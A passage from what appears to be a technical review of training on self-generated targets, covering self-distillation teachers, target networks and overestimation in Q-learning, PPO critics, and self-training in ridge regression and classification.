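A frozen teacher scored 71.9 in the same maths experiment, slightly below the 72.9 from copying the student in full every ten steps. Other comparisons, however, favoured averaged teachers over frozen ones. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a frozen teacher kept training stable but consistently did worse than an averaged one, because it did not reflect what the student had learned. *It Takes Two* (2026), which trains models to handle private information appropriately, also reports the best overall results with an averaged teacher. *PE-OPSD* (2026) tested an image generator for 500 steps. The frozen teacher kept up early on, but its best results were worse than those of an averaged teacher with a = 0.999. Averaging with a = 0.9 badly degraded the pictures.

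Two studies found the opposite, that freezing the teacher worked better than updating it. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), a frozen teacher gave the best balance of safety and general ability, while both collapsed when the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way toward the student's at each step. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that the same 5% rate was worse than freezing for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Training made the student more confident and its answers shorter, and the updated teacher then pushed it further in the same direction.

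The averaging rate explains part of the disagreement, since the averages that worked took in 1% or less of the student's weights per step. The task probably matters too. In the multilingual study, the model already behaves safely in widely used languages and training spreads that behaviour to other languages, so a frozen teacher has what the student needs. A student that must build on newly learned skills gains more from a teacher that is updated during training. This is only a rough guide, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that a 1% rate worked best for maths and a frozen teacher worked best for tool use.

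Freezing the teacher does not prevent forgetting either. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained one model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn, training with the 5% average collapsed after the third subject. With the teacher frozen instead, the maths score still fell from 56.4 to 34.4 by the end. The model trained with GRPO improved less at first but finished above the original model in every category.

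### Drift from the extra information

The extra information given to the teacher can itself harm the model. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, used the model's current weights as the teacher and showed the teacher a solution with a verified answer. With the usual KL loss, Qwen3-8B improved from 61.4% to 84.1% on held-out problems from the training set's source, but fell from 51.9% to 43.8% on four other maths benchmarks.

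A teacher that sees the solution can confidently predict some next steps that a student without it could only guess. Jukić and Titov found that, among the 10% of positions where the original model was least certain, the teacher gave at least 80% probability to a token that the student gave at most 10% in 27% of cases. Training on such targets makes the student overconfident. Because the teacher and student share weights, each shift also changes the teacher's later targets, so the drift compounds.

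Their first remedy replaces KL with a loss that weights each token by half the square root of the product of the two models' probabilities. If the teacher gives a token 0.9 and the student gives it 0.01, the weight is 0.05, compared with 0.9 under KL. If the student gives it 0.5 instead, the weight is 0.34. The teacher therefore influences the student mainly on tokens to which the student already assigns a reasonable probability.

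The second remedy is a penalty on the squared distance from a recent checkpoint of the student, refreshed every 64 steps. For next-token distributions p and q, the distance is

d = 2·arccos(Σ √(p·q)),

which is zero when they are identical and π when they share no tokens. With both remedies and an optimiser that accounts for how strongly each weight affects the predictions, the model reached 82.7% on the held-out problems and 60.5% on the other benchmarks, averaged over ten runs. Jukić and Titov then changed the teacher, with and without the penalty.

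| Teacher | Other benchmarks, with penalty | Other benchmarks, without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 60.5% | 53.8% |
| Snapshot every 125 steps | 60.8% | 55.1% |
| Running average, a = 0.995 | 61.2% | 56.4% |
| Frozen | 57.9% | 55.7% |

The penalty adds 6.7 points when the teacher uses the current weights, and switching to an older teacher instead recovers at most 2.6 of those points. The penalty helps even with a frozen teacher, where there is no feedback through the targets, so it must also limit damage from the extra information.

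Slow drift can continue from one refresh to the next, as it can in reinforcement learning when developers periodically reset the reference model. That drift helped in this experiment. Refreshing the checkpoint every 16 steps gave 80.2% accuracy on the held-out problems and 58.8% on the other benchmarks, compared with 71.8% and 55.6% when it was never refreshed. But the penalty did not make up for a poor loss. Combined with ordinary KL and the same optimiser, it reached only 50.6% on the other benchmarks, below the untrained model.

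Training with the ordinary KL loss also made agreement between answers a misleading sign of accuracy. On the other benchmarks, as agreement among sixteen answers rose from moderate to strong, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 53% to 43% with the ordinary loss but rose from 60% to 89% with Jukić and Titov's method. A model trained with the ordinary loss would therefore be a poor source of majority-vote labels.

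### Targets that depend on the solution shown

The teacher's target also depends on which correct solution is in its prompt. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, measured this on 500 maths problems with Qwen3-8B. They held the problem, the student's partial answer and the teacher's weights fixed, and swapped one correct solution for another. The next-token targets could change sharply. In one example, the five most likely tokens under one solution included only one of the five most likely under the other.

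Saadi and Wang hide a random part of the solution from the teacher, typically 30% of its tokens, and average the teacher's predictions over four such versions. This made the targets less sensitive to the choice of solution on 80.4% of the problems. Averaging over K versions divides the variance from the random hiding by K, but it does not guarantee that different solutions give the same target. In four models, average accuracy on three maths competitions was 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than when the teacher saw the full solution.

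The teacher is frozen here, so these errors do not feed back into later targets. Like wrong votes, they can still accumulate if training repeatedly pairs a problem with the same solution. Jukić and Titov keep several verified solutions per problem and draw one at random at each step, which turns some of that error into noise.

### Students that become worse teachers

When the student becomes the next teacher, it also has to be good at using the extra information. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReSAIL* with language-model agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. In each cycle, the agent attempts a set of tasks and summarizes what it can learn from each attempt. A frozen copy of the agent then reads the summaries and acts as the teacher for 30 updates. The trained student starts the next cycle as both agent and teacher.

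With an existing method called OEL, Qwen3-8B's success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 57.0% to 66.7% after one cycle of training, then fell to 61.7% after the second and 41.4% after the third, which is lower than before training.

To find the cause, Jin, Xu and colleagues gave successive versions of the smaller Qwen3-4B the same tasks with the same summaries. In one variant of the training, success with a summary fell from 61.5% after the first cycle to 44.8% after the third. The model had become worse at using summaries because training adjusted only how it behaved without them. In the simple model, this means g, the gain from the extra information, shrinks with each cycle.

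To counter this, they add a second KL term that keeps the student's predictions close to those of the cycle's teacher when both are given the same summary. With this term, the success rate with a summary rose from 58.9% to 70.3% over the same cycles. They also train only on the 5% of steps where the summary changes the teacher's predictions most. With the full method, Qwen3-8B reached 70.8%, 73.4% and 78.4% in the three cycles.

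The summaries may not have to be part of this term. When the agent worked without summaries, Qwen3-4B scored 65.9% with a version of the term that kept the student close to the teacher without using them, 67.2% with the version that used them, and 45.6% with neither version. Staying close to a recent snapshot seems to provide most of the benefit. The reported error bars cover only the randomness in generating actions, so the spread between training runs is unknown.

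### When a constant output is a perfect solution

Image models that learn without labels face a more basic problem. They are often trained to make the student's representation of one altered view of a photograph match the teacher's representation of another. A model that gives every image the same representation does this perfectly, even with unlimited data and no noise. Suppose the representation is a weight times a single feature, and the feature has a correlation of 0.9 between views. The student's best weight is then 0.9 times the teacher's. If each student becomes the next teacher, the weight halves in about seven rounds. If the teacher is instead a running average of the student's weights with a = 0.99, halving takes about 693 rounds, but the weight still goes to zero.

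BYOL, from 2020, combined an averaged teacher with an extra prediction layer on the student's side. In this example, that layer can absorb the factor of 0.9, so the representation need not shrink. DINO, from 2021, also used an averaged teacher. It subtracted the average output to prevent any single output from dominating, then sharpened the result to prevent the outputs from becoming uniform. DINOv3, released by Meta in 2025, still averages its teacher. Its representations of small image regions deteriorated in long runs, so it adds a loss that keeps the similarities between regions close to those in an earlier snapshot of the teacher. LeJEPA, published by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun in the same year, needs no separate teacher. It pushes the representations towards a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, which rules out a constant output.

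## Value estimates trained on other value estimates

Reinforcement learning researchers used delayed copies of a network to supply targets several years before BYOL. Each target is a single number, so accumulated errors are easier to calculate than they are for text or images.

The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size. An agent can learn values by playing each game to the end and adding up the rewards, which gives a Monte Carlo return. These returns are right on average but noisy. Bootstrapping needs only one real reward, r, before each update:

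V(s) ← V(s) + η·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)],

where s′ is the next state and η the step size.

### Why discounting keeps noise bounded

Suppose the agent keeps a table with a separate number for every state and replaces each number with its exact expected target. If every old entry was within d of the true value, every new entry is within γ·d, because the rewards are correct and the old error enters only through γ·V(s′). An update that shrinks errors in this way is called a contraction. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* that when targets are estimated from samples, the expected error after a round is at most γ times the old error plus the error of the new fit. The feedback factor in the one-number model is therefore γ. At γ = 0.99, the accumulated error levels off at a standard deviation of 7.1s if each round adds an independent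 error with standard deviation s, and at 100b if every round adds the same error b.

Without discounting, the error in a value estimate grows with the length of the task. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error at the start of a chain of states equals the sum of the residuals along it, where a residual is the gap between an estimate and its target. Random residuals with a typical size of 0.01 add up to about 0.64 over 4,096 steps. The training loss measures only the individual residuals, so it can be tiny while the estimate for the first state is badly wrong.

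They tested this on a simulated combination lock, a row of states in which one action moves the agent forward, the other sends it back to the start, and every step costs 1. On recordings without mistakes, the error of one-step bootstrapping grew about a thousandfold as the row went from 512 to 4,096 states. If the residuals had stayed the same size, the error would have grown 2.8-fold if they were random and eightfold if they all had the same sign, so the individual residuals must have grown too.

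Adding up several real rewards before bootstrapping shortens the chain of estimates. But the recorded actions may be worse than those the agent would choose now, and every bad one systematically lowers the target. Targets that spanned 64 steps worked well on clean recordings of the lock but failed once the recordings contained any wrong moves. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues propose extending a target through a recorded action only if the network rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. On six sets of simulated robot tasks, their method succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 49% for the best fixed length, although 77% of its targets still spanned a single step.

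### How the maximum turns noise into bias

An agent that chooses between actions needs a value Q(s, a) for each action a. Q-learning trains these values towards

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

the reward plus the discounted value of the action that currently looks best. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest of them usually is not, because an action can look best thanks to a lucky error. With independent normal errors, the better-looking of two equally good actions is overrated by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of ten by 1.54. Economists know the same effect in auctions as the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that if ten people bid for an item worth the same to all of them, a bidder with a perfect estimate wins only about once in five hundred auctions.

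Taking the maximum of several value estimates can overestimate the true value even when the errors are not random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that if the estimates for ten equally good actions have errors that sum to zero and have a root-mean-square size of 1, the highest estimate is at least 1/3 too high.

Suppose the maximum is too high by b in every state, and let e be the resulting error in the values themselves. Each target then contains an error of γ·(e + b), so the values settle where e = γ·(e + b), which gives

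e = γ·b/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 this is 99b. If every fit adds a fresh error with standard deviation 0.1 to the estimated value of each of ten equally good actions, b is 0.154 and the values end up about 15 too high. Without the maximum, the same errors would leave a random error of about 0.7. Unlike the error of a wrong majority vote, this bias shrinks with more data. It is proportional to the noise, so four times as much data per fit halves both.

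A uniform overstatement would be harmless, since the agent only compares actions. But *Averaged-DQN* (Anschel, Baram and Shimkin, 2016) points out that the overstatement is larger in states where several actions have similar values. Suppose one move leads to a state with ten actions worth 1 each, and another to a state with a single action worth 1.1. With errors of 0.1, the first state looks worth 1.15 on average, so the worse move tends to look better.

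Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found large overestimates in DQN, a deep network that learns to play Atari games from the screen. In two games with extreme overestimates, scores dropped when the overestimates began. The games were deterministic, so the errors came from the learning process, not from chance events in the games.

### Delayed targets, second estimators and averages

DQN computes its targets with a target network, a copy of its own weights that it refreshes only every few thousand steps. This prevents an update from immediately changing its own target and gives the network time to fit each target accurately. The bias from taking the maximum remains, because the frozen copy's estimates also contain errors.

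The contraction acts only when the copy changes, so long intervals between refreshes slow learning, while short ones leave a larger error in each fit. A rough fit is enough while the values are still far off, but later progress needs more accurate fits. When values are stored in a table, Weissmann and colleagues prove that the interval should grow by a factor of γ^(−2/3) at each refresh, which at γ = 0.99 means doubling about every 103 refreshes. In their tests on a small grid world and a lunar landing game, learning sometimes failed with short intervals, was fast but then stalled with medium ones, and was slow but succeeded with long ones. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that if the target never changes, the combined error of the network and its target cannot shrink steadily to zero.

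Double Q-learning trains two sets of values to avoid the upward bias of taking a maximum over noisy estimates. It picks the action with the highest value in one set and uses the other set's value for that action. If the two sets have independent errors, an action overestimated in the first is no more likely to be overestimated in the second, so the bias is zero when the actions are equally good. When the actions differ in value, the bias is negative because the first set sometimes picks a worse one. The double estimate is therefore not always closer to the true value. If one of two actions is better by one standard deviation of the noise, the ordinary maximum is too high by 0.20 standard deviations on average, and the double estimate is too low by 0.24.

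Double DQN, the version that van Hasselt, Guez and Silver tested on Atari, avoids training a second network by using the target network to evaluate the action. But the target network is an earlier copy of the network that chooses the action, so it shares many of its errors. If the two networks' errors are normal, equally large and have a correlation of 0.8, 80% of the overestimate remains. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. Training two sets of values in one network, with separate output layers, reduced the overestimate in 42 games and improved the score in 47.

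Making the two sets more independent did not always help. Fully separate networks often produced values that were too low, and their typical score was 23% above Double DQN's instead of 31%. Giving each of these networks its own store of experience reduced overestimation further but substantially lowered the scores.

Averaged-DQN reduces the noise itself by averaging the last K networks to compute each target. Anschel and colleagues analyse a row of states in which each leads to the next. In DQN, an error made m states further on reaches the first state with weight γ^m, so the variance there is

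σ²·(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …),

or about 50σ² for a long row at γ = 0.99. Averaging reduces it at least K-fold. The reduction can be much larger, because an error from a distant state passes through several averages on its way back. For K = 10 their formula gives about 1.1σ², some 45 times less than DQN. On the other hand, the average target is 5.5 rounds old, so old errors also take about 5.5 times as many rounds to fade.

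The table gives average scores over seven runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Game | DQN | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 245 (125) | 382 (20) | 382 (24) | – |
| Seaquest | 3,775 (1,576) | 5,740 (665) | 9,962 (1,947) | 10,475 (2,927) |
| Asterix | 196 (80) | 6,960 (999) | 8,008 (244) | 8,365 (619) |

DQN scored slightly below random play on Asterix, where its values diverged. Averaging prevented the divergence and lowered the value estimates in all three games, as expected if noise drives the overestimation. The evidence that averaging steadies training is weaker for Seaquest, where the runs differed more at K = 15 than under DQN, though less in proportion to the score. The analysis assumes that errors in successive networks are independent, and averaging cannot remove an error that all K networks share.

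### When the feedback factor exceeds 1

In a table, changing one state's value leaves the others alone. A neural network generalises, so an update to one state can also change the value that serves as its target. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the danger with an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997. A single weight w gives one state a value of w and the next state a value of 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. Updating only the first state changes w by

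η·(γ·2w − w) = η·(2γ − 1)·w.

If γ is above 1/2, this change has the same sign as w, so it pushes w away from zero. Increasing w by 1 raises the estimate by 1 but the target by 2γ, so the gap between them widens with each update. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update and by a factor of more than 11,000 in a hundred updates. Sampling noise does not contribute to this growth, though it may supply the first small error.

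The divergence depends on which states the agent updates. Under its own behaviour, the agent would visit the second state often enough for that state's updates to bring w back to zero. Off-policy data, collected under some other behaviour, can leave out those updates. The "deadly triad" is the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation (using a network or formula instead of a table) and off-policy data. In this example, a target network only slows the growth of w. If the network fits each frozen target fully, every refresh multiplies w by 2γ, or 1.98.

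To see how often this happens in practice, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues ran 336 variants of DQN on each of 57 Atari games, three times each. True values could not exceed 100, but 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning produced estimates above that. Separating selection from evaluation, without delaying the evaluating network, cut the share to 33%, and the variants that evaluated with a target network were the most stable. Estimates never grew without bound, but they often passed a million before falling back below 100. The two-state example does the same if the model has a second trainable number, so extra flexibility can eventually correct the error. Yet larger networks exceeded 100 more often, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

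### Networks without a delayed copy, and networks that stop learning

Researchers have more recently tried to do without the target network. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) proves that normalising the outputs of each layer and penalising large weights can stabilise bootstrapped training. Its algorithm, PQN, needs neither a target network nor a large store of old experience, and it trains up to 50 times faster than traditional DQN on Atari. PQN also relies on fresh experience from many parallel games, which makes the data less off-policy. As *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) explains, PQN's targets combine real rewards over several steps, which reduces bootstrapping.

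Long training on moving targets can also damage a network's ability to learn, a problem called plasticity loss. Researchers measure it by how well the network can still fit new random labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms: units that stop responding to any input, growing weights, and features that become redundant. A network in this state can't correct its old errors even when its targets improve. One remedy is to reset the last layers while keeping the stored experience.

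In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added controlled noise to the observations and actions of simulated robots. The noise could speed up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier ones. In the most difficult noisy settings, instability from bootstrapping was the main cause of failure, ahead of gradual plasticity loss.

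### Value models for language models

A value model, or critic, predicts the final reward of a partly written answer so that training can credit individual tokens. It was a standard part of PPO, the method developers used for much of the early training on human preferences. The critic's targets often mix bootstrapped estimates with the final reward, in proportions set by a number λ. At λ = 0 the target is a one-step bootstrap, and at λ = 1 it is the final reward. In between, the final reward has weight λ^k in the target for a token k positions before the end. At λ = 0.95 and k = 100, that weight is 0.6%, so nearly all of the target comes from the critic's own estimates.

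Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced a collapse in PPO to errors in the critic's value estimates. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on competition maths, starting the critic from a reward model that had learned to score only finished answers. The critic undervalued the early parts of an answer. Training then over-rewarded early tokens, and the answers became shorter. Training the critic on complete returns first, and setting λ = 1 for its targets, raised accuracy on AIME from 5.6% to 41.9%.

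It is unclear how much of that gain came from removing bootstrapping. The run meant to omit this change scored 29.4%, but its results on three of the four measures are identical to those of a run that used λ = 1 for the critic and changed a different setting. The comparison may therefore have tested something else.

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), a critic trained with λ = 0.99 soon explained almost all the variance in its targets. The targets were easy to fit because they contained the critic's previous estimates, so the close fit did not mean that the critic predicted the real rewards accurately. Training on the final reward instead made both the reward and the AIME score more stable.

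Bootstrapping can hurt even when there is no final reward. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) found that, for runs cut off by a system crash, treating the remaining value as zero led to faster learning than using the critic's estimate. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that most language-model training now uses Monte Carlo returns, and calls it an open question whether more bootstrapping could help.

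A critic can be useful even if its own estimates are never used as training targets. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) trains the critic on final rewards and subtracts its prediction from the reward, as GRPO does with the group average. Errors in the critic then make the policy's gradient noisier but do not change its average. This holds even if the critic sees a reference solution, provided its extra information does not depend on the tokens it is judging. In self-distillation, by contrast, showing the teacher the solution changes the target. Critics with extra information gave the highest training reward in all four comparisons with a 4-billion-parameter model, though each used only two or three seeds. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a value, and attributes part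 of the earlier trouble with critics to their being too simple.

### Which findings apply to self-generated text

Taking the maximum also biases scores upward in any loop that keeps the best-scored of several answers or models. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a model worse by e, tested with a measurement whose standard deviation is also e. The change passes if it appears to be an improvement, which happens 16% of the time. When it passes, the test overstates its effect by 1.53e on average, so a loss of e looks like a gain of about 0.5e. Scoring the winner again on new questions removes this overstatement from the reported gain. Double Q-learning uses a second estimator for the same reason.

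But the factor of 99 does not apply to such a loop. In Q-learning, the inflated estimate becomes part of the next target. A text loop usually passes on only the chosen answer or weights, which can be scored again in the next round. A bad choice still does harm, but its inflated score does not accumulate unless the loop reuses it.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) notes that next-token prediction does not accumulate errors step by step as value learning does, since each target is the token that actually follows. If the model wrote the text itself, errors can still pass from one round of training to the next, but they do not pass backwards along the answer through a chain of estimates.

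Training on self-generated text does not benefit from the contraction either, because a model refitted to its own unfiltered samples has no real rewards or discounting to shrink old errors. The model's probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot grow to a million as Q-values can, and a check for exploding numbers would not detect the model's drift.

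## When training on one's own predictions helps

A model's own predictions can be better training targets than the labels it first learned from. If those labels contained random errors, the first model averaged some of them out, and a second model trained on its predictions can remove more. But refitting also removes some of what the first model got right, so the gain depends on whether the errors shrink faster than the correct part of the predictions.

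### Ridge regression on fixed inputs

Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising the squared error plus k times the sum of the squared coefficients. Suppose the inputs vary along independent directions, and let a direction's strength s be the sum of the squared input values along it. If ordinary least squares would give that direction the coefficient b*, ridge regression minimises

s·(b − b*)² + k·b²,

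and the solution is b = b*·s/(s + k). The penalty therefore shrinks weak directions the most.

If the next model trains on the same inputs, labelled with the first model's predictions, the first model's coefficient replaces b* and the fit shrinks it by the same factor again. With k = 1, five further rounds leave 62% of the first model's coefficient in a direction with s = 10, but only 3% in a direction with s = 1. Nothing after the first fit is random, so the learning rule alone can narrow a model.

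This can help because label noise with variance σ² gives b* an error variance of σ²/s, which is largest in weak directions. The table shows the expected squared error of the predictions, summed over the training inputs, for these two directions, with a true coefficient of 1 in each and σ² = 4.

| Further rounds | Error from lost signal | Error from remaining noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 4.31 | 4.64 |
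| 1 | 0.86 | 2.98 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 2.32 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 2.87 | 1.28 | 4.14 |
| 10 | 5.22 | 0.49 | 5.71 |

Two further rounds are best here. If σ² were 1, the first fit would already have the right penalty, and every further round would make the fit worse.

Refitting helps in this example because the original penalty was too weak. A single fit with k = 4 would have done slightly better, with an error of 3.66. But if the weak direction contains no signal, three further rounds at k = 1 give an error of 2.89, compared with 3.00 for the best single penalty. Repeated shrinkage separates strong directions from weak ones more sharply than one penalty can.

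### Denoising and signal forgetting

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyse a loop that uses new inputs in each round. Their linear model has more features (p) than examples (n), and only the labels for the first fit contain noise. Each later round labels n new inputs with the previous model's exact predictions and finds the smallest coefficients that reproduce those labels. The fit has no penalty, but n examples span only n of the p dimensions, so it discards whatever the previous model had learned about the others.

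In their simplest case, the inputs have variance s along one direction and 1 along all others, and the true coefficients lie entirely along the strong direction, with squared length r². With τ = p/n − 1, the prediction error after t further rounds approaches B(t) + V(t) for large p and n, where

B(t) = r²s·[1 − (s/(s+τ))^(t+1)]²

V(t) = V(t−1)/(1+τ) + τr²·s^(2t+1)/(s+τ)^(2t+2)

and V(0) = σ²/τ + τr²s/(s+τ)².

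B(t) is the lost signal. Its shrinkage factor is the same as in ridge regression, but with τ in place of k. V(t) is the random error. Each round keeps a fraction n/p of the old random error and adds a little more, because the new inputs are a random sample.

With twice as many features as examples (τ = 1), s = 25 and r² = σ² = 1, the error is 1.07 after the first fit, 0.62 after two further rounds and 1.18 after five. It eventually approaches 25, the error of a model that predicts zero for everything.

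An intermediate number of rounds can be best only if the directions differ in strength. At s = 1 the formulas reduce to

r² + [σ²/τ − r²/(1+τ)]/(1+τ)^t,

which moves steadily towards r², the error of always predicting zero. Refitting then helps only if the first model was worse than that.

Wu and colleagues' simulations matched the formulas. The error also fell and then rose when the strengths declined gradually across directions. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, behaved similarly with label noise of 0.4, and the improvement lasted longer at 0.8. The theory does not cover neural networks, so the classifier result supports the general pattern more than the formulas.

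They also derive a way to estimate the best stopping round without clean test data, using the original noisy labels, which are still information from outside the loop.

### Fresh noise in every round

In *Model Collapse Demystified*, Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024) study a similar regression loop in which every round adds new noise to the labels. With d features, T₀ ≥ d + 2 examples per round and label noise of variance σ₀², a final model trained on T examples with noise variance σ² has an expected error of about

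σ²·φ/(1−φ) + t·σ₀²·φ₀/(1−φ₀),

where φ = d/T, φ₀ = d/T₀ and t is the number of synthetic rounds. The second term grows linearly, as in Ott's version of the loop. For 300 features, 600 examples per round and σ₀ = 0.2, each round adds 0.04. A final model with T = 1,000 and σ = 0.1 would have an error of 0.004 if it learned from clean data and 0.40 after ten synthetic rounds.

In Dohmatob and colleagues' setup, the examples outnumber the features and the final fit has no penalty, so nothing shrinks the old errors. In Wu and colleagues' loop, old errors shrink and little new error enters. Self-training therefore improves a regression model only if some form of shrinkage removes noise faster than the loop adds noise and loses signal. Adding a penalty to Dohmatob and colleagues' final fit can help, but they show that a penalty whose size was tuned for clean data can make the error grow as the synthetic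 dataset gets larger.

Shrinkage only does harm when there is no noise. When Dohmatob and colleagues removed the noise from the synthetic labels but used half as many examples as features, the error still rose. This happened only once if every round reused the same inputs, but the error kept rising if each round drew new ones.

Training a language model on sampled text is closer to the loop with fresh noise, because each sample is a random draw, while training it on the teacher's full probabilities is closer to the loop without fresh noise.

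### Retraining on hard labels

A classifier can remove noise by rounding. If it gives an image a 60% probability of being a cat, the hard label is "cat". Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) prove in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* that one round of retraining on such labels can raise accuracy. Their proof assumes two classes with a gap between them, and labels flipped independently with a probability p close to one half. For d features and a fixed gap, the proof also requires the number of examples to lie roughly between d/(1−2p)² times a logarithmic factor and d²/(1−2p)². They suspect that the upper limit comes from their method of proof.

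The gap between classes matters because a classifier can correct wrong labels far from the boundary, where most of the neighbouring labels are right. In a simulation with well-separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With the same number of wrong labels but little separation, retraining did not improve accuracy. It also matters that the labelling errors are independent. If one breed of dog were consistently labelled as a cat, the model would learn the mistake and repeat it.

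Das and colleagues tested the method on labels that had been randomised to protect privacy. In the noisiest CIFAR-10 experiment, 33% of the given labels were correct, but the model first trained on them predicted the correct class for 59% of the same images. Retraining on all the predictions raised test accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%. Retraining only on the 31% of images where the prediction matched the given label raised it to 63.8%. On those images, 76% of the labels were correct, because the predictions and the given labels are partly independent and so rarely match on the same wrong class.

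Retraining a model on its own predictions can help even when they are slightly less accurate than the given labels. In the least noisy experiment on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the predictions were 66.5% accurate and the given labels 68.1%, yet retraining on the predictions raised test accuracy from 55.8% to 57.0%. The model's mistakes may have been less harmful than random label errors, perhaps because it confuses similar classes.

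### Which way to move

Sometimes the information missing from a loop is a single number. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, train a ridge student on new inputs labelled by a ridge teacher, then combine the two as

(1 − ξ)·(teacher's prediction) + ξ·(student's prediction).

The student alone can be better or much worse than the teacher. The best combination is better than the teacher for almost every choice of the two penalties, but the best ξ can be negative.

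Suppose the teacher shrinks a coefficient to 0.5 and the student shrinks it further to 0.25, and the two are combined with weight ξ on the student and 1 − ξ on the teacher. If the best value is 0.3, ξ should be 0.8. If the best value is 0.7, the teacher has already shrunk the coefficient too much, and ξ should be −0.8, which moves the result away from the student. The teacher's and student's predictions are the same in both cases. Dang and colleagues prove that unlabelled data cannot determine the best weight in general, but a small labelled sample can.

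Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue more generally that "Exact self-imitation has no improvement direction". The standard training loss is lowest when the new model matches its target exactly, so a model trained on its own distribution minimises the loss by staying the same. Training on a finite sample does change the model, but nothing makes that change favour better answers.

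Zenil and colleagues accept that models can improve on data they generate themselves if an independent standard defines success, such as the rules of chess or a proof checker. They also count any other objective that moves the model usefully as part of the learning system. A ridge penalty is such an objective, so the regression results do not contradict them. But the penalty only favors small coefficients and contains no information about any particular answer, so it provides much less information than a proof checker does.

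Their argument also does not rule out better use of what a model already contains. Computation cannot add information about the outside world to its inputs, but it can make the information already there usable. In a version of their example, one of the eight entries in a list is marked, so the list contains 3 bits of information about the mark's position. A program that has read four entries has obtained 2 of those bits on average, and it can get the rest by reading on. Similarly, further training may bring out knowledge that pretraining left in a model's weights but that its answers rarely use.

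### Improvement from unchecked samples

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) fine-tuned language models once on their own solutions to about 10,000 programming problems, without checking whether the solutions were correct. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and its pass@5 from 53.5% to 71.6%. All six models they tested improved on pass@1.

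They agree that training a model on its own unaltered samples gives an expected gradient of zero. Their method changes the target by sampling at a different temperature and excluding unlikely tokens. Suppose the temperature is 2, which replaces each probability with its square root before rescaling, and sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 70%.

| Position in the program | Original probabilities | Target probabilities |
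|---|---|---|
| One right token | 0.96, and four errors at 0.01 | 1 |
| Three workable approaches | 0.50, 0.30, 0.16, and four errors at 0.01 | 0.43, 0.33, 0.24 |

The target removes the unlikely errors in both rows, and in the second row it also spreads probability more evenly over the workable approaches. This more even spread could explain why pass@5 rose more than pass@1 in most of the models. Adjusting only the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct never raised its score above 43.5%, because the same temperature must be used at both kinds of position.

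The samples did not need to be correct solutions. At a temperature of 2 with no tokens excluded, about 62% of them contained no usable code, but training on them still raised pass@1 to 48.1%. The method relies on unlikely tokens usually being mistakes. That is plausible for code, but relying on it would be harmful where rare answers matter. Zhang and colleagues compared many settings by their LiveCodeBench scores, so their choice of settings may have introduced outside information. They trained for only one round, so the results do not show whether more rounds would keep helping.

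In *Self-Verified Distillation*, training on unfiltered samples made Qwen3-4B worse at programming. Those samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.8, which favours the most likely option at every position. The difference in temperature may explain why the two experiments' results differ, but the experiments also used different versions of the model and different training problems.

### Moving information between problems

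Zenil and colleagues treat the model's distribution as a whole, but a neural network uses the same weights for many related questions. Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 correctly with probability 0.9 and 24 × 17 with probability 0.4, and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. If it is then trained to fit samples from both questions and has to treat them alike, it will answer each correctly with probability 0.65. Average accuracy has not changed, but a majority vote now tends to be right on both questions. This may be how vote training corrected some wrong majority answers on questions outside the training set.

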